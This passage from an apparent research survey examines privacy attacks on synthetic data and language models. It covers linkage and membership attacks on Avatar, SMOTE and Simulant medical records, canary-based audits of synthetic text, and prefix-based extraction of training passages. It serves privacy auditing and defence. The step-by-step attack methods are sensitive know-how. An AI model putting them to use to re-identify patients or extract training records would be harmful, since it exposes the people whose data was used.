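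LevAtt itself measures similarity, so its success shows that similarity can still be useful. It works because Ward and colleagues chose a measure that fits the way language models write and compared members with non-members instead of applying a fixed limit. But it can miss memorized data. If a model writes a memorized 17.5 as 17.500, the Levenshtein distance grows although the number is the same.

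Ward and colleagues also propose a defence that makes the model more likely to pick digits to which it assigns lower probability. They strengthened the defence until LevAtt's AUC fell to about 0.55 or the attack's success at a false-positive rate of 10% fell below 12.5%. This blocks LevAtt with little loss of quality, but they acknowledge that it does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

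### People spread over linked tables

Most databases spread a person's data over several tables. A bank may have one table of customers and another of transactions, with a customer number linking the two. A distance test or attack that looks at one table at a time can miss what the links reveal.

*Finding Connections* illustrates this with an invented bank where every customer in the training data has 100 transactions and every other customer has one, but the two groups are otherwise identical. Attacks on single tables do no better than guessing, while an attack that considers each customer together with all their transactions has an AUC of 0.999. The example proves that single-table attacks can miss leakage that is visible when the tables are combined. It does not involve memorization in the sense used so far, because the training customers differ from the others as a group, and removing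 any one of them would change nothing.

The attack, MT-MIA, trains a neural network on the synthetic database alone. The network turns each person, with all linked rows, into a short list of numbers. The attacker then measures how far the target's list lies from the nearest synthetic person's list. This is again a distance to the closest record, calculated on the whole person and not on one row. The experiments used three real databases, with 1,000 people in the training data of each, and compared MT-MIA with the best of three single-table attacks:

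| Generator and database | Best single-table AUC | MT-MIA AUC | Members found with no false positives, single-table | Members found with no false positives, MT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM, California census | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0% | 7% |
| ClavaDDPM, airline customers | 0.69 | 0.66 | 7% | 17% |
| RelDiff, California census | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0% | 15% |
| RelDiff, airline customers | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0% | 0% |

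RelDiff is another diffusion model for linked tables. In the first three rows, MT-MIA has the lower AUC but identifies more people with certainty. An auditor who looked only at AUC would choose the single-table attack and miss about 150 of the 1,000 people whom MT-MIA picks out from RelDiff's California data. The results vary between runs, though. For ClavaDDPM on the California census, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% averaged 9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

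In the MIDST challenge, by contrast, the winners ignored the linked tables, and entries that used them often did worse. Competitors there had to infer membership only for individual transactions, while MT-MIA infers it for each person as a whole.

The part of the network's output that leaked the most differed between databases. In the best run on ClavaDDPM's California data, an attack on the part that describes linked rows found 18% of members without a false positive, while an attack on the part that describes the person's own row found none. In the airline data, the linked-row attack found 0.2% and the own-row attack found 36%. An outsider would not know which part to use. The combined score, which doesn't require that knowledge, found 3% in the California run and 16% in the airline run.

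## Synthetic patient records

Hospitals, disease registries and clinical trials often have small datasets, so each patient can have a large influence on the generator. According to *Our solutions*, a customer web page from Octopize, a French company that sells synthetic data software, small datasets raise the risk of re-identification because people in them are more likely to be unique. Rare conditions increase that risk. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a Korean cohort of 5,831 people, of whom only 48 had had a stroke.

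Just knowing that someone is in a dataset can also reveal a diagnosis. Everyone in one widely used trial dataset has HIV, and everyone in the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset had a breast tumour, benign or malignant.

### Patients built from their neighbours

Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, attacked three methods that suit small medical datasets because they are quick and need no neural network. Each method picks a real patient as the "seed", finds the k real patients most similar to it, and combines real records into a synthetic one.

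SMOTE, which researchers first designed to add examples of rare classes to training data, places the synthetic patient on the line between the seed and one of its neighbours:

synthetic = seed + λ × (neighbour − seed), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

If the seed is 50 years old with a blood pressure of 120, the neighbour is 60 with a blood pressure of 140, and λ is 0.3, the synthetic patient is 53 with a blood pressure of 126.

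Avatar, the method Octopize sells, mixes the neighbours and leaves out the seed. It first compresses the columns into a smaller number of combined variables and looks for neighbours there. The synthetic patient, called an avatar, is a weighted average of the k neighbours, converted back to the original columns. The weight of each neighbour is proportional to:

(1 / distance from the seed) × (1/2)^j × r

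Here j is a random rank from 1 to k, different for each neighbour, and r is a random number from an exponential distribution. The middle factor halves with each rank, so a few neighbours usually dominate the average even when k is large.

Simulant copies each column from a randomly chosen neighbour of a seed record, keeping strongly correlated columns together, and multiplies the values by random numbers close to 1. Its developers claimed that this noise provides differential privacy. Lautraite and colleagues disagree because the method chooses the seed and neighbours from the real data without adding noise, and because multiplying a zero leaves it unchanged.

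Hospitals, universities, companies and government agencies use Avatar. Two research groups have used it to publish synthetic data, one on placebo patients from a multiple sclerosis trial and the other from a genetic study of the same disease. Both reported using k = 2, which puts every avatar on a line between two real patients and makes it possible to reconstruct some of those patients' records.

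### What the hidden rate measures

Avatar's developers described the method as carrying "no risk of reidentification". They supported this with DCR, the distance ratio and two measures of their own, all calculated after generation. The main one is the hidden rate:

hidden rate = share of real patients whose closest avatar is not the one generated from them

The other measure, local cloaking, is the number of avatars that lie closer to a patient than the patient's own avatar does. Both measures use distances between the compressed records.

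On the breast cancer data, with Avatar's default of k = 10, the hidden rate was 97.55%. That means 438 of the 449 patients had some other avatar closer to them than their own. For the median patient, 85 avatars were closer. An attacker who matched every patient to the nearest avatar would get only 11 right.

The hidden rate is therefore one minus the success rate of a particular attack. It does not limit how well a better attack could do, and Avatar's design has an obvious weakness that such an attack could exploit. Each avatar is a mixture of its seed's neighbours, so it may be far from the seed but in a predictable place.

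Suppose five patients weigh 41, 50, 52, 60 and 61 kg, and Avatar uses only weight, with k = 2. The 41 kg patient's nearest neighbours weigh 50 and 52 kg, so their avatar always weighs between 50 and 52 kg. If the release contains an avatar of 51.5 kg, the closest real patient weighs 52 kg. But that patient's neighbours weigh 50 and 60 kg, so their avatar could weigh anything from 50 to 60 kg. If avatars spread evenly over each range, the 41 kg patient is five times as likely as the 52 kg patient to be the seed.

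Lautraite and colleagues built their linkage attack on this idea:

1. Run Avatar 200 times on the real data, keeping track of which patient each avatar came from.
2. For each patient, fit a multidimensional bell curve to that patient's 200 avatars.
3. For each released avatar, take the closest real patients as candidates and calculate how likely each one's curve is to produce it.
4. Choose the most likely candidate, and treat its lead over the runner-up as a measure of confidence.

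They used a more flexible estimate of the distribution for SMOTE and Simulant, whose outputs do not follow a bell curve. They tested the attack on the breast cancer data, the records of 2,139 patients in the HIV trial, and 20,640 Californian housing records. All results below are for k = 10.

| Data and method | Hidden rate | Correct links, closest record | Correct links, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
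| Breast cancer, Avatar | 97.55% | 0.45% | 10.20% |
| Breast cancer, Simulant | 95.55% | 4.81% | 5.32% |
| Breast cancer, SMOTE | 46.10% | 43.79% | 47.53% |
| HIV trial, Avatar | 86.86% | 4.24% | 29.23% |
| HIV trial, Simulant | 98.41% | 1.84% | 2.79% |
| HIV trial, SMOTE | 41.84% | 50.38% | 53.83% |
| Housing, Avatar | 91.93% | 6.41% | 21.47% |
| Housing, Simulant | 99.07% | 0.81% | 1.82% |
| Housing, SMOTE | 45.42% | 49.76% | 35.35% |

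On the breast cancer data, the likelihood attack linked about 46 of 449 avatars to the correct record. Linking each avatar to the closest record was right for about two, and random guessing would be right for about one. On the HIV trial data, the likelihood attack linked 29% of avatars correctly. Among the tenth of avatars with the highest-confidence links, it was right for 54%.

The hidden rate ranks the three methods in the same order as the likelihood attack on the HIV trial and the housing data, but on the breast cancer data it wrongly favours Avatar over Simulant. The percentages can also seem more reassuring than they should. A hidden rate of 86.86% on the HIV trial means that 281 patients were closest to their own avatar, when chance alone would give about one.

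Plain distance beat the new attack in one case, SMOTE on the housing data, by 49.76% to 35.35%. Distance does so well there because SMOTE places each synthetic record a fraction λ of the way from a seed record to a neighbour. When λ is below one half, the synthetic record is closer to the seed, so choosing the closest record should be right up to about half the time. The likelihood attack has to estimate the shape of many thin lines from 200 points, and its results on these data also varied more between runs. A distance check would correctly reject SMOTE here, but it fails on Avatar because Avatar moves records away from their seeds.

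Raising k lowers the risk from Avatar but does not remove it. Even with k = 100, the attack linked 3.5% of the HIV trial's avatars correctly. Raising k also makes the avatars less useful. Classifiers trained on avatars of the breast cancer patients were right 93% of the time with k = 2 and 78% with k = 20, compared with 98% when trained on real data.

### How realistic the attacks are

The main linkage attack requires the complete original dataset, which an outsider would rarely have. Lautraite and colleagues use it as a benchmark because European data protection authorities treat the ability to link records about one person as a sign that data are not anonymous. They also tried a weaker attacker who has one patient's full record and the released synthetic data, and simulates Avatar on that data instead of the real data.

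This attacker found the right avatar for 17% of patients in the HIV trial and 24% of the housing records, but only 2.6% of the breast cancer patients. An older attack, which measures distance in the compressed space, did about as well on the HIV trial (19%), while measuring distance in the original columns found only 2%. Distance can therefore work if the attacker knows which space to measure it in. These tests assume that the person is in the data and that the attacker already knows their record, so a correct link alone tells the attacker little new.

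The membership attack is more directly relevant to harm. It combines the scores of several existing attacks, calculated in both the original and the compressed columns, and learns how to weight them from 50 shadow datasets. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it identified roughly 50% to 70% of members for SMOTE and Avatar with k = 10, and about 20% for Simulant on the two medical datasets. The winning attack in the MIDST challenge identified 25% for diffusion models when it had only synthetic data. Lautraite and colleagues drew the shadow datasets from the same pool of records that the attack was later tested on. Jälkö and colleagues have shown that this can make people look more vulnerable than they are.

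They also tested whether the release helps an attacker guess a missing attribute. The attacker knows all but one of a patient's values and predicts the missing one from the five most similar synthetic records. As a baseline, they made the same prediction from the records of real people outside the training data. Avatar's synthetic records gave better predictions than the baseline for every column of the breast cancer data and 88% of the columns of the HIV trial. Simulant's did so for 70% and 28% of the columns, respectively. Because the baseline already accounts for what can be inferred from the population, Avatar's advantage comes from the particular patients in its input.

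Octopize set out its position before *Neighborhood Watch* appeared. Its *Linkage attack on synthetic data* tests two forms of linkage, compares the company's hidden rate with academic measures, and concludes that the risk is negligible "under realistic conditions". The weaker attacker's 2.6% on the breast cancer data roughly fits that conclusion, but the 17% on the HIV trial does not. Octopize's *Why the Avatar method doesn't use Differential Privacy?* describes adding noise as complex, expensive and hard to control, and argues that measuring the privacy of the generated data is more robust, but the hidden rate measures only one weak attack.

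Lautraite and colleagues sent their findings to the companies concerned and waited 90 days before publishing. One unnamed company met with them several times to discuss the attacks.

### Clinical notes

Clinical notes are even more distinctive than tables. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of a large set of hospital discharge notes contained a medical term that occurred in no other note. In some sections, such as medication, over 96% of notes had a unique combination of terms. Synthetic notes that keep a patient's combination of conditions and drugs can therefore identify the patient even if every sentence is new.

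Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, tested whether rewriting discharge notes in a new style would hide whose notes had been used. They extracted key phrases from notes already stripped of names and other identifiers, and asked GPT-3.5 to write a patient description containing the phrases in order. They then trained a classifier to assign diagnosis codes, using either real or synthetic notes, and attacked it. The attacker has the original note and looks for signs, such as unusual confidence, that the classifier has learned from it.

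| Notes used to train the classifier | Attack AUC | True-positive rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,033 real notes | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic versions of the same notes | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

The classifier was trained only on synthetic notes, but its outputs still differed between the original notes and other patients' notes. Cutting the number of key phrases from 1,000 to 250 lowered the advantage by at most 0.03. A classifier trained on the synthetic notes was almost as good as one trained on the real notes, so the phrases that made the synthetic notes useful probably also carried information about each patient.

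This is evidence about a classifier trained on the notes, and only indirectly about the notes themselves. It is also a worst case, because the attack was trained using the same classifier it targeted and notes whose membership was already known. An outsider would first have to train an imitation of the classifier.

Wu and colleagues' system, Term2Note, splits each note into up to six sections, extracts the medical terms from each, and trains a small language model with differential privacy to write the sections from the terms. The privacy guarantee covers single notes, so a patient with many notes has less protection.

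In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe a preliminary privacy evaluation. They measured the cosine distance from each synthetic note to the nearest of about 122,000 training notes, and did the same for 204 real notes held out of training. On average, the synthetic notes were much further away. Wu and colleagues place this in a "membership inference attack" framework, but they don't guess whether any note was in the training data. Their method is the holdout comparison that developers use for tables, applied to text.

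They also planted five canaries, invented records with names, addresses and dates of birth, in the training data, repeating each 100 times. Without differential privacy, three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes. With a privacy parameter of 8, none did, and the model no longer ranked the canaries as the most likely of 10,000 candidate strings. In the distance evaluation, the notes generated without differential privacy overlapped most with the held-out notes, which was a hint of this difference but did not show that those notes could contain someone's address. The canary test is small, and zero out of five is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%. Few real details would occur 100 times in the training data.

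### Asking a medical model about a patient

If a hospital releases a language model trained on its notes instead of the notes themselves, outsiders can ask the model about particular patients. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) measured what outsiders could learn this way. The researchers continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of American family practices, with names left in. They then prompted it with different amounts of information about a patient and had GPT-5 judge whether the generated note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

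A model can guess a diagnosis from age and sex alone, so the study compared patients whose notes were in the training data with patients whose notes were not. For each diagnosis, it used 200 patients from each group, matched on age, sex and number of notes. Half of each group had the diagnosis.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC for the diagnosis | Gain over patients outside the training data |
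|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same and the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The last row contains only what an appointment reminder might show. For HIV, the AUC was 0.82 for patients in the training data and about 0.50 for those outside it. For abortion, it was 0.91 and about 0.62, so some of the success came from population patterns. These AUCs cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, on average about a third for HIV and abortion. With the appointment details, every patient whom the model described as having HIV did have it. But nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with 0.9% of the training patients, so such a disclosure could be much less reliable among ordinary patients.

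With the same details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained a run of at least 30 tokens copied from the patient's own notes. This number overstates the harm, because about 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the copied passages also occurred in other patients' notes. An overlap check would count all of this as memorization. It would also miss a diagnosis that the model reveals by naming a drug or paraphrasing, as would the BLEU score, which van Velzen and colleagues found reassuringly low.

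Ronaghi and colleagues chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, trained a model on identifiable notes, and tested it without the later training that chat assistants receive. They present the results as evidence that such leakage can occur, not as a general estimate of how much to expect.

### When attacks find little

Some attacks on synthetic health data have failed. Kim and colleagues generated records from their Korean cohort with CTGAN and with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds records. Across both generators and four diseases, their membership attack had AUCs between 0.496 and 0.502. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified about 5% of members, about the same as random guessing.

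Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic records to predict diseases, and the attacker in this test sees only the classifiers' predictions, not the records. The classifiers predicted the diseases poorly, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.65, so their confidence could hardly carry much information about individuals. The result supports only the conclusion that outsiders who see nothing but such a classifier's predictions cannot tell on average who was in the training data. Kim and colleagues argue that the attack could detect meaningful leakage, but they did not try it on a release known to leak, as Massoli and Spagnuolo did with their attack.

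An average also hides the risk to the rare patients who motivated the study, because identifying all 48 stroke patients with certainty would have raised the AUC by only 0.004.

Kim and colleagues' distance results are somewhat more informative. The typical distance to the nearest synthetic record was the same for training patients as for patients left out of training, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But they treat the 99th percentile of these distances as the risk to the most exposed 1% of patients. A larger distance means less exposure, so that percentile describes the patients furthest from any synthetic record. Near-copies would show up at the 1st percentile, which they do not report.

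Attacks can also fail because the generator has learned very little. In *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues (2026) compared eleven generators on measurements of gene activity from about 1,000 breast cancer patients and about 5,000 patients with various cancers. Attacks on CTGAN had AUCs near 0.5, but it had learned so little that, on the larger dataset, classifiers trained on its output achieved less than a tenth of the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of classifiers trained on real data. A conditional variational autoencoder produced useful data, but the best attack on it reached an AUC of 0.91. Öztürk and colleagues also concluded that distance to the closest record is "not a reliable standalone privacy proxy", because its relation to leakage changed with the attack and how they scored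 the attack.

A near-chance result therefore means more when the generator has clearly learned something. The simplest model in the comparison was a multivariate normal distribution that stores only averages and covariances for each group of patients. Classifiers trained on its synthetic data performed about as well as those trained on real data. The best attack on the model had an AUC of about 0.57, which is a little above chance, but this low figure cannot be due to useless data.

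## Synthetic text that reveals training documents without repeating them

Ronaghi and colleagues questioned a language model. A hospital can prevent outsiders from doing this by releasing synthetic letters and keeping its model private. But training the model on one patient's letter can slightly change the wording of all the synthetic letters it writes. The change can be too small to notice in any one letter and still be measurable across the whole release.

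### Small shifts across a whole release

Suppose the letter about the coach crash contains 50 different pairs of neighbouring words. A generator trained without the letter would write each pair about 400 times in 100,000 synthetic letters. If training on the letter made each pair 2.5% more likely, each would occur about 410 times. The release would then contain about 20,500 occurrences of these pairs instead of 20,000, or one extra for every 200 letters. No synthetic letter would have to mention a crash, and an overlap check would find nothing unusual.

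Counts like these typically vary by about the square root of their average, so by about 20 here. A rise of 10 in one pair is weak evidence, and an attack using only that pair would have an AUC of about 0.64. If the pairs vary independently, the total over all 50 rises by 500 against a typical variation of about 141, and the AUC is about 0.99. With only 1,000 synthetic letters, the AUC using all 50 pairs would be 0.60.

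Real attacks do worse than this, because word pairs don't vary independently and the attacker has to estimate how often each would occur without the letter. The letter may also shift the generator's topics more than its choice of particular words. A generator trained on the letter might write slightly more often about road accidents or bereavement without sharing any of the letter's wording.

### Planted film reviews and news stories

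In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues looked for such traces by planting canaries in two collections of training data, one of 43,296 film review excerpts and one of 120,000 news articles. For each collection, they prepared 1,000 canaries, chose half at random, added 12 copies of each to the training data, and fine-tuned the open language model Mistral-7B on the result. They then used short prompts naming a sentiment or a news topic to generate about as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

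Some canaries were real texts held back from training. Mistral generated the others with settings that gave them a perplexity of about 250. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. At a perplexity of 250, each word is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 250 equally likely words.

The bigram attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the release and uses the counts to estimate how probable the canary is:

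P(next word | word) = (times the pair occurs + 1) / (times the first word occurs + V)

V is the number of different words in the release. Adding 1 keeps a pair that never occurs from giving the whole canary a probability of zero. The attacker multiplies these probabilities over the canary's words, then divides the result by its average over four reference models, two trained with the canary and two without. For comparison, Meeus and colleagues also ran the similarity attacks described earlier, using each canary's 25 closest synthetic texts. In the last attack in the table, the attacker has access to the fine-tuned model and uses the probability it gives the canary.

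| Canaries | Shared words (Jaccard), AUC | Embeddings, AUC | Bigrams, AUC | Attack on the model, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, real text | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.911 |
| Film reviews, generated text | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.999 |
| News, real text | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.993 |
| News, generated text | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.996 |

The bigram attack beat both similarity attacks every time. It uses every sentence in the release, while a similarity attack discards all but the 25 closest texts. Giving the attacker more synthetic text improved the bigram attack but made little difference to the similarity attacks. Longer sequences were less useful than word pairs. For generated canaries in the film reviews, the AUC was 0.62 with pairs, 0.58 with three-word sequences and 0.53 with four-word sequences.

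Meeus and colleagues also counted directly how much of each canary's text turned up in the synthetic reviews. For this they used 50-word canaries inserted 16 times, and compared releases from reference models trained with and without each canary:

| Sequences from the canary | Found in the release, trained with it | Found in the release, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 29.6 | 28.0 |
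| 4 words | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each release had about 685,000 words. A canary's word pairs occurred 198.0 times on average when the canary was in the training data and 195.9 times when it was not, a difference of about 1%. An overlap check on runs of eight or more words would almost never have told the two cases apart.

One canary about the film *The Sum of All Fears* shows why shared wording can mislead. Its longest match with the synthetic reviews was 26 to 30 characters whether or not the model had trained on it, because the matches were mostly the film's title. The bigram measure did separate the two cases. The canary's average error per word, which is lower when its word pairs are more common in the synthetic reviews, was 7.73 and 7.80 for the two models trained with it and between 7.99 and 8.30 for the three trained without it.

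Some leaks in the experiment were closer to copying. The canary that the attack identified most confidently contained "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row, and so did the synthetic reviews. The repeated phrase made up most of a 52-character match between the canary and the reviews, about twice as long as the matches in the reference releases.

### Canaries that the text never echoes

The generated canaries were almost perfectly detectable from the model but much harder to detect from its text. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack on the model found 97% of the canaries planted among the film reviews, while the bigram attack on the text found 4%. A model can memorize a strange sentence without ever writing anything like it when prompted for a film review.

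As Meeus and colleagues made the canaries stranger, up to random strings of words, the attack on the model kept improving. The bigram attack improved at first, then got worse until it did no better than guessing. An auditor who plants random strings and fails to detect them in the synthetic text may therefore have learned only that the generator doesn't write random strings. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, describes this finding and calls for auditing methods designed for synthetic text.

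Their remedy is a canary that starts with real text and ends with unpredictable text. The real opening makes the generator more likely to start writing something similar, and the unpredictable ending is easier to memorize. On film reviews, the bigram attack's AUC was 0.67 for fully generated canaries, 0.76 for canaries with 30 real words out of 50, and 0.74 for fully real ones. On news, the best mixture had 20 real words and scored 0.72, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 for the two extremes. With 1,000 canaries, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the easiest canaries to find were the fully real ones on film reviews and the fully generated ones on news.

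### A second model trained on the synthetic emails

Word pairs can't capture a shift in topic or a habit of phrasing that spans several words. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair counts with a language model. They suggest that the effect may be related to "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences even though the output is about something else.

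Their audit at Google had five steps:

1. Prepare 6,000 canaries, and choose 3,000 at random to insert. Withhold the other 3,000.
2. Fine-tune Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which US regulators had made public. In the main experiment, ten copies of each inserted canary replace 6.4% of the emails.
3. Have the fine-tuned model write 100,000 synthetic emails.
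4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on the synthetic emails. This is the attack model.
5. Score each canary by how much more probable it became for the attack model.

The score is:

s(c) = log P(c | attack model) − log P(c | original Gemma)

Subtracting the second term corrects for canaries that were easy to predict from the start. If the inserted canaries score higher than the withheld ones, the synthetic emails carry information about the inserted ones. The auditor needs only one release and no reference models, but training the attack model took as much computing as fine-tuning the generator, about four hours on 32 of Google's chips.

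Gemma generated most of the canaries from a prompt to write an internal email at an American energy company around the year 2000. Mitchell and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that, when raised, makes a model choose less likely words more often. At 0.8 the canaries read like ordinary office emails, and at 2.0 they start normally and drift into nonsense. The researchers also tested real Enron emails held back from training, random tokens, and canaries with a real opening and a generated ending, following *The Canary's Echo*.

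### Measuring the leak

Mitchell and colleagues report leakage as μ, a quantity taken from a version of differential privacy. For an attack with a given threshold:

μ = Φ⁻¹(true-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. An attack that correctly identifies 75% of members but wrongly flags 25% of non-members has a μ of 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as the point where leakage becomes concerning. Random guessing gives a μ of 0. In effect, μ is the distance between two bell curves of equal width, one for the members' scores and one for the non-members'. With 3,000 canaries in each group, their estimate cannot exceed 7.17, the value for perfect separation.

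The leakage estimate is the largest gap, in either direction, over all thresholds that leave at least 30 canaries on each side, so it is above zero even when there is no leakage. At the strictest threshold, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 0.13.

| Canaries | Copies of each | μ, bigram attack | μ, attack model | Found at 1% false positives, bigram attack | Found at 1% false positives, attack model |
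|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, temperature 0.8 | 10 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Generated, temperature 2.0 | 10 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Real opening, generated ending | 10 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Real Enron emails | 10 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Generated, temperature 0.8 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Generated, temperature 2.0 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

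With ten copies, the bigram attack was barely distinguishable from guessing for most canaries. The attack model, trained on the same 100,000 emails, found about a third of the temperature-2.0 canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the scores had followed two bell curves separated by a μ of 2.50, the attack would have found 57% of those canaries at that rate, so the largest gap must have been at another threshold.

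The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bigram attack. Mitchell and colleagues ran it on one release without the reference models that Meeus and colleagues used, so it did not correct for canaries whose word pairs are common anyway. The attack model's score includes that correction, which may explain some of its advantage. For their main comparison, Mitchell and colleagues also used the highest μ reached at any point in the attack model's training, which an outsider without labelled canaries could not do.

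The results of Mitchell and colleagues are consistent with a diffuse signal but do not show how it was spread. The canaries shared a prompt with the real emails and made up 6.4% of the training data, so a faithful generator would write something like a canary in about one email in 16. Mitchell and colleagues did not report how many of the 100,000 emails resembled a particular canary. The weak bigram results are evidence against much word-for-word copying, especially of random tokens, where copied pairs would be easy to spot.

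### The canaries in the pseudocode

The paper's pseudocode doesn't match its description of the audit. The pseudocode lists the inserted canaries among the inputs for training the attack model, and passes them through the same routine that plants them in the Enron emails. That attack model would have been trained on the canaries themselves, so its scores would not be evidence about the synthetic emails.

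The prose and the training settings in the appendix both describe fine-tuning on the 100,000 synthetic emails and mention no canaries. The results support this description. The first model, which did train on ten copies of each canary, identified the highest-temperature canaries perfectly. If the attack model had passed over the same copies five times, it should have done about as well, but it found only 24% to 33% of the canaries made at temperatures of 2.0 or above and almost none of the random ones. The pseudocode therefore probably misstates what Mitchell and colleagues ran.

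### Releasing text instead of the model

Both studies found that attacks on the model were much stronger than attacks on its text. In *The Canary's Echo*, a canary had to occur about 8 to 16 times as often in the training data for the text to reveal it as clearly as the model did. Mitchell and colleagues found this difference for most kinds of canary and concluded that keeping the model private gives significant protection.

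The protection depends on how much text the hospital releases. Mitchell and colleagues tested only releases of 100,000 emails, and the bigram attack in *The Canary's Echo* became stronger with more text. Letting customers keep generating letters therefore weakens the protection.

Testing the model also doesn't identify which records its text exposes. Meeus and colleagues compared scores from attacks on the model and on its output for the same canaries, and found correlations of only 0.20 for film reviews and 0.23 for news. Some canaries that were hard to detect from the model were easy to detect from its output.

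### How far canaries resemble patients

When Mitchell and colleagues inserted each canary three times instead of ten, the attack model found 2.8% of the temperature-0.8 canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, down from 17.2%. They give no results for attacks on the synthetic emails with canaries inserted only once. A patient whose letter occurs once among several hundred thousand is probably much safer from this attack than the main results suggest.

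Real data can also be repetitive. Hospital records contain many near-copies, so a patient with ten similar notes may be closer to a canary inserted ten times than to one inserted once. Canaries also help auditors, who can repeat and inspect an invented email without exposing anyone.

The real Enron emails are the canaries most like ordinary records. Even with ten copies, they leaked less than the generated canaries. Their μ was 1.45, and 12.3% were found at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1%. The bigram attack would have missed nearly all of this leakage.

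### Records that nobody planted

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) attacked real records without planting canaries in *SynBench*, a benchmark for generators of private text. They picked the most unusual texts in each dataset, those furthest from the others in an embedding space. They drew 100 training sets, each with a 50% chance of containing one of these texts, and generated a synthetic dataset from each. The attacker fitted a model of short word sequences to the synthetic data, used it to compute the probability of the target text, and calibrated that probability against four reference sets of real text.

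The AUC was 0.82 for a Llama model fine-tuned without differential privacy on financial news sentences. With 100 trials, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.90. The result shows that a real record can leave a detectable trace without being repeated, although the targets were chosen as a worst case.

The high score may be partly due to the small training sets. The financial dataset has 3,876 sentences, and Sun and colleagues kept about two thirds of them as reference data for the attacker, so each training set contained at most about 1,300. A single sentence is a larger share of that training data than 12 copies of a canary are among 43,296 film reviews. Hospitals that want to share notes on a rare disease also have few documents to train on.

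The financial sentences are also public, and Sun and colleagues found signs that some of them were in the models' original training data. Across the benchmark, datasets estimated to overlap more with that data tended to be easier to attack. Confidential letters that the models were not originally trained on might leak less.

Bigrams also don't always give the strongest signal on real records. Sun and colleagues later re-ran the attacks from *The Canary's Echo* on unusual records inserted once, and the best version reached AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71 against generators fine-tuned without differential privacy. Their own best measure, again chosen after seeing the results, reached 0.64 to 0.83. On three of the four datasets, that measure compared embeddings instead of words.

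## Extracting and reconstructing training records

In a membership attack, the attacker already has the whole record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Extraction and reconstruction recover data the attacker did not have before. Extraction recovers text from a model, and reconstruction recovers records from synthetic data or published statistics.

Sampling from a generator is a poor way to find out what someone could extract from it. Suppose only one in a billion letters generated by a hospital's model starts with the same 50 tokens as a particular patient's letter, but when given those tokens, the model produces the patient's next 50 half the time. A release of 100,000 synthetic letters has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing the full 100-token passage. Someone who knows the opening and can query the model needs two attempts on average to get the next 50 tokens.

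### Completing a passage from its opening

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual test of extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of training text and prompts the model with the first 50, the prefix. The model then adds the most likely next token 50 times. If the result exactly matches the other 50 tokens, the suffix, the passage counts as extracted.

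This test gives a yes or no from a single attempt. But most people who use a language model get sampled output, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can lead to many continuations. Probabilistic extraction measures the chance that sampling produces the exact suffix:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

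A tester who has the passage can calculate p by running it through the model once. An attacker needs 1/p samples on average to see the suffix, and ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If every token in the suffix has the same probability, the numbers are:

| Probability of each token | p for 50 tokens | Samples needed on average | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
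| 99% | 61% | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 | 38 |
| 90% | 0.52% | 194 | 580 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 | 210,000 |

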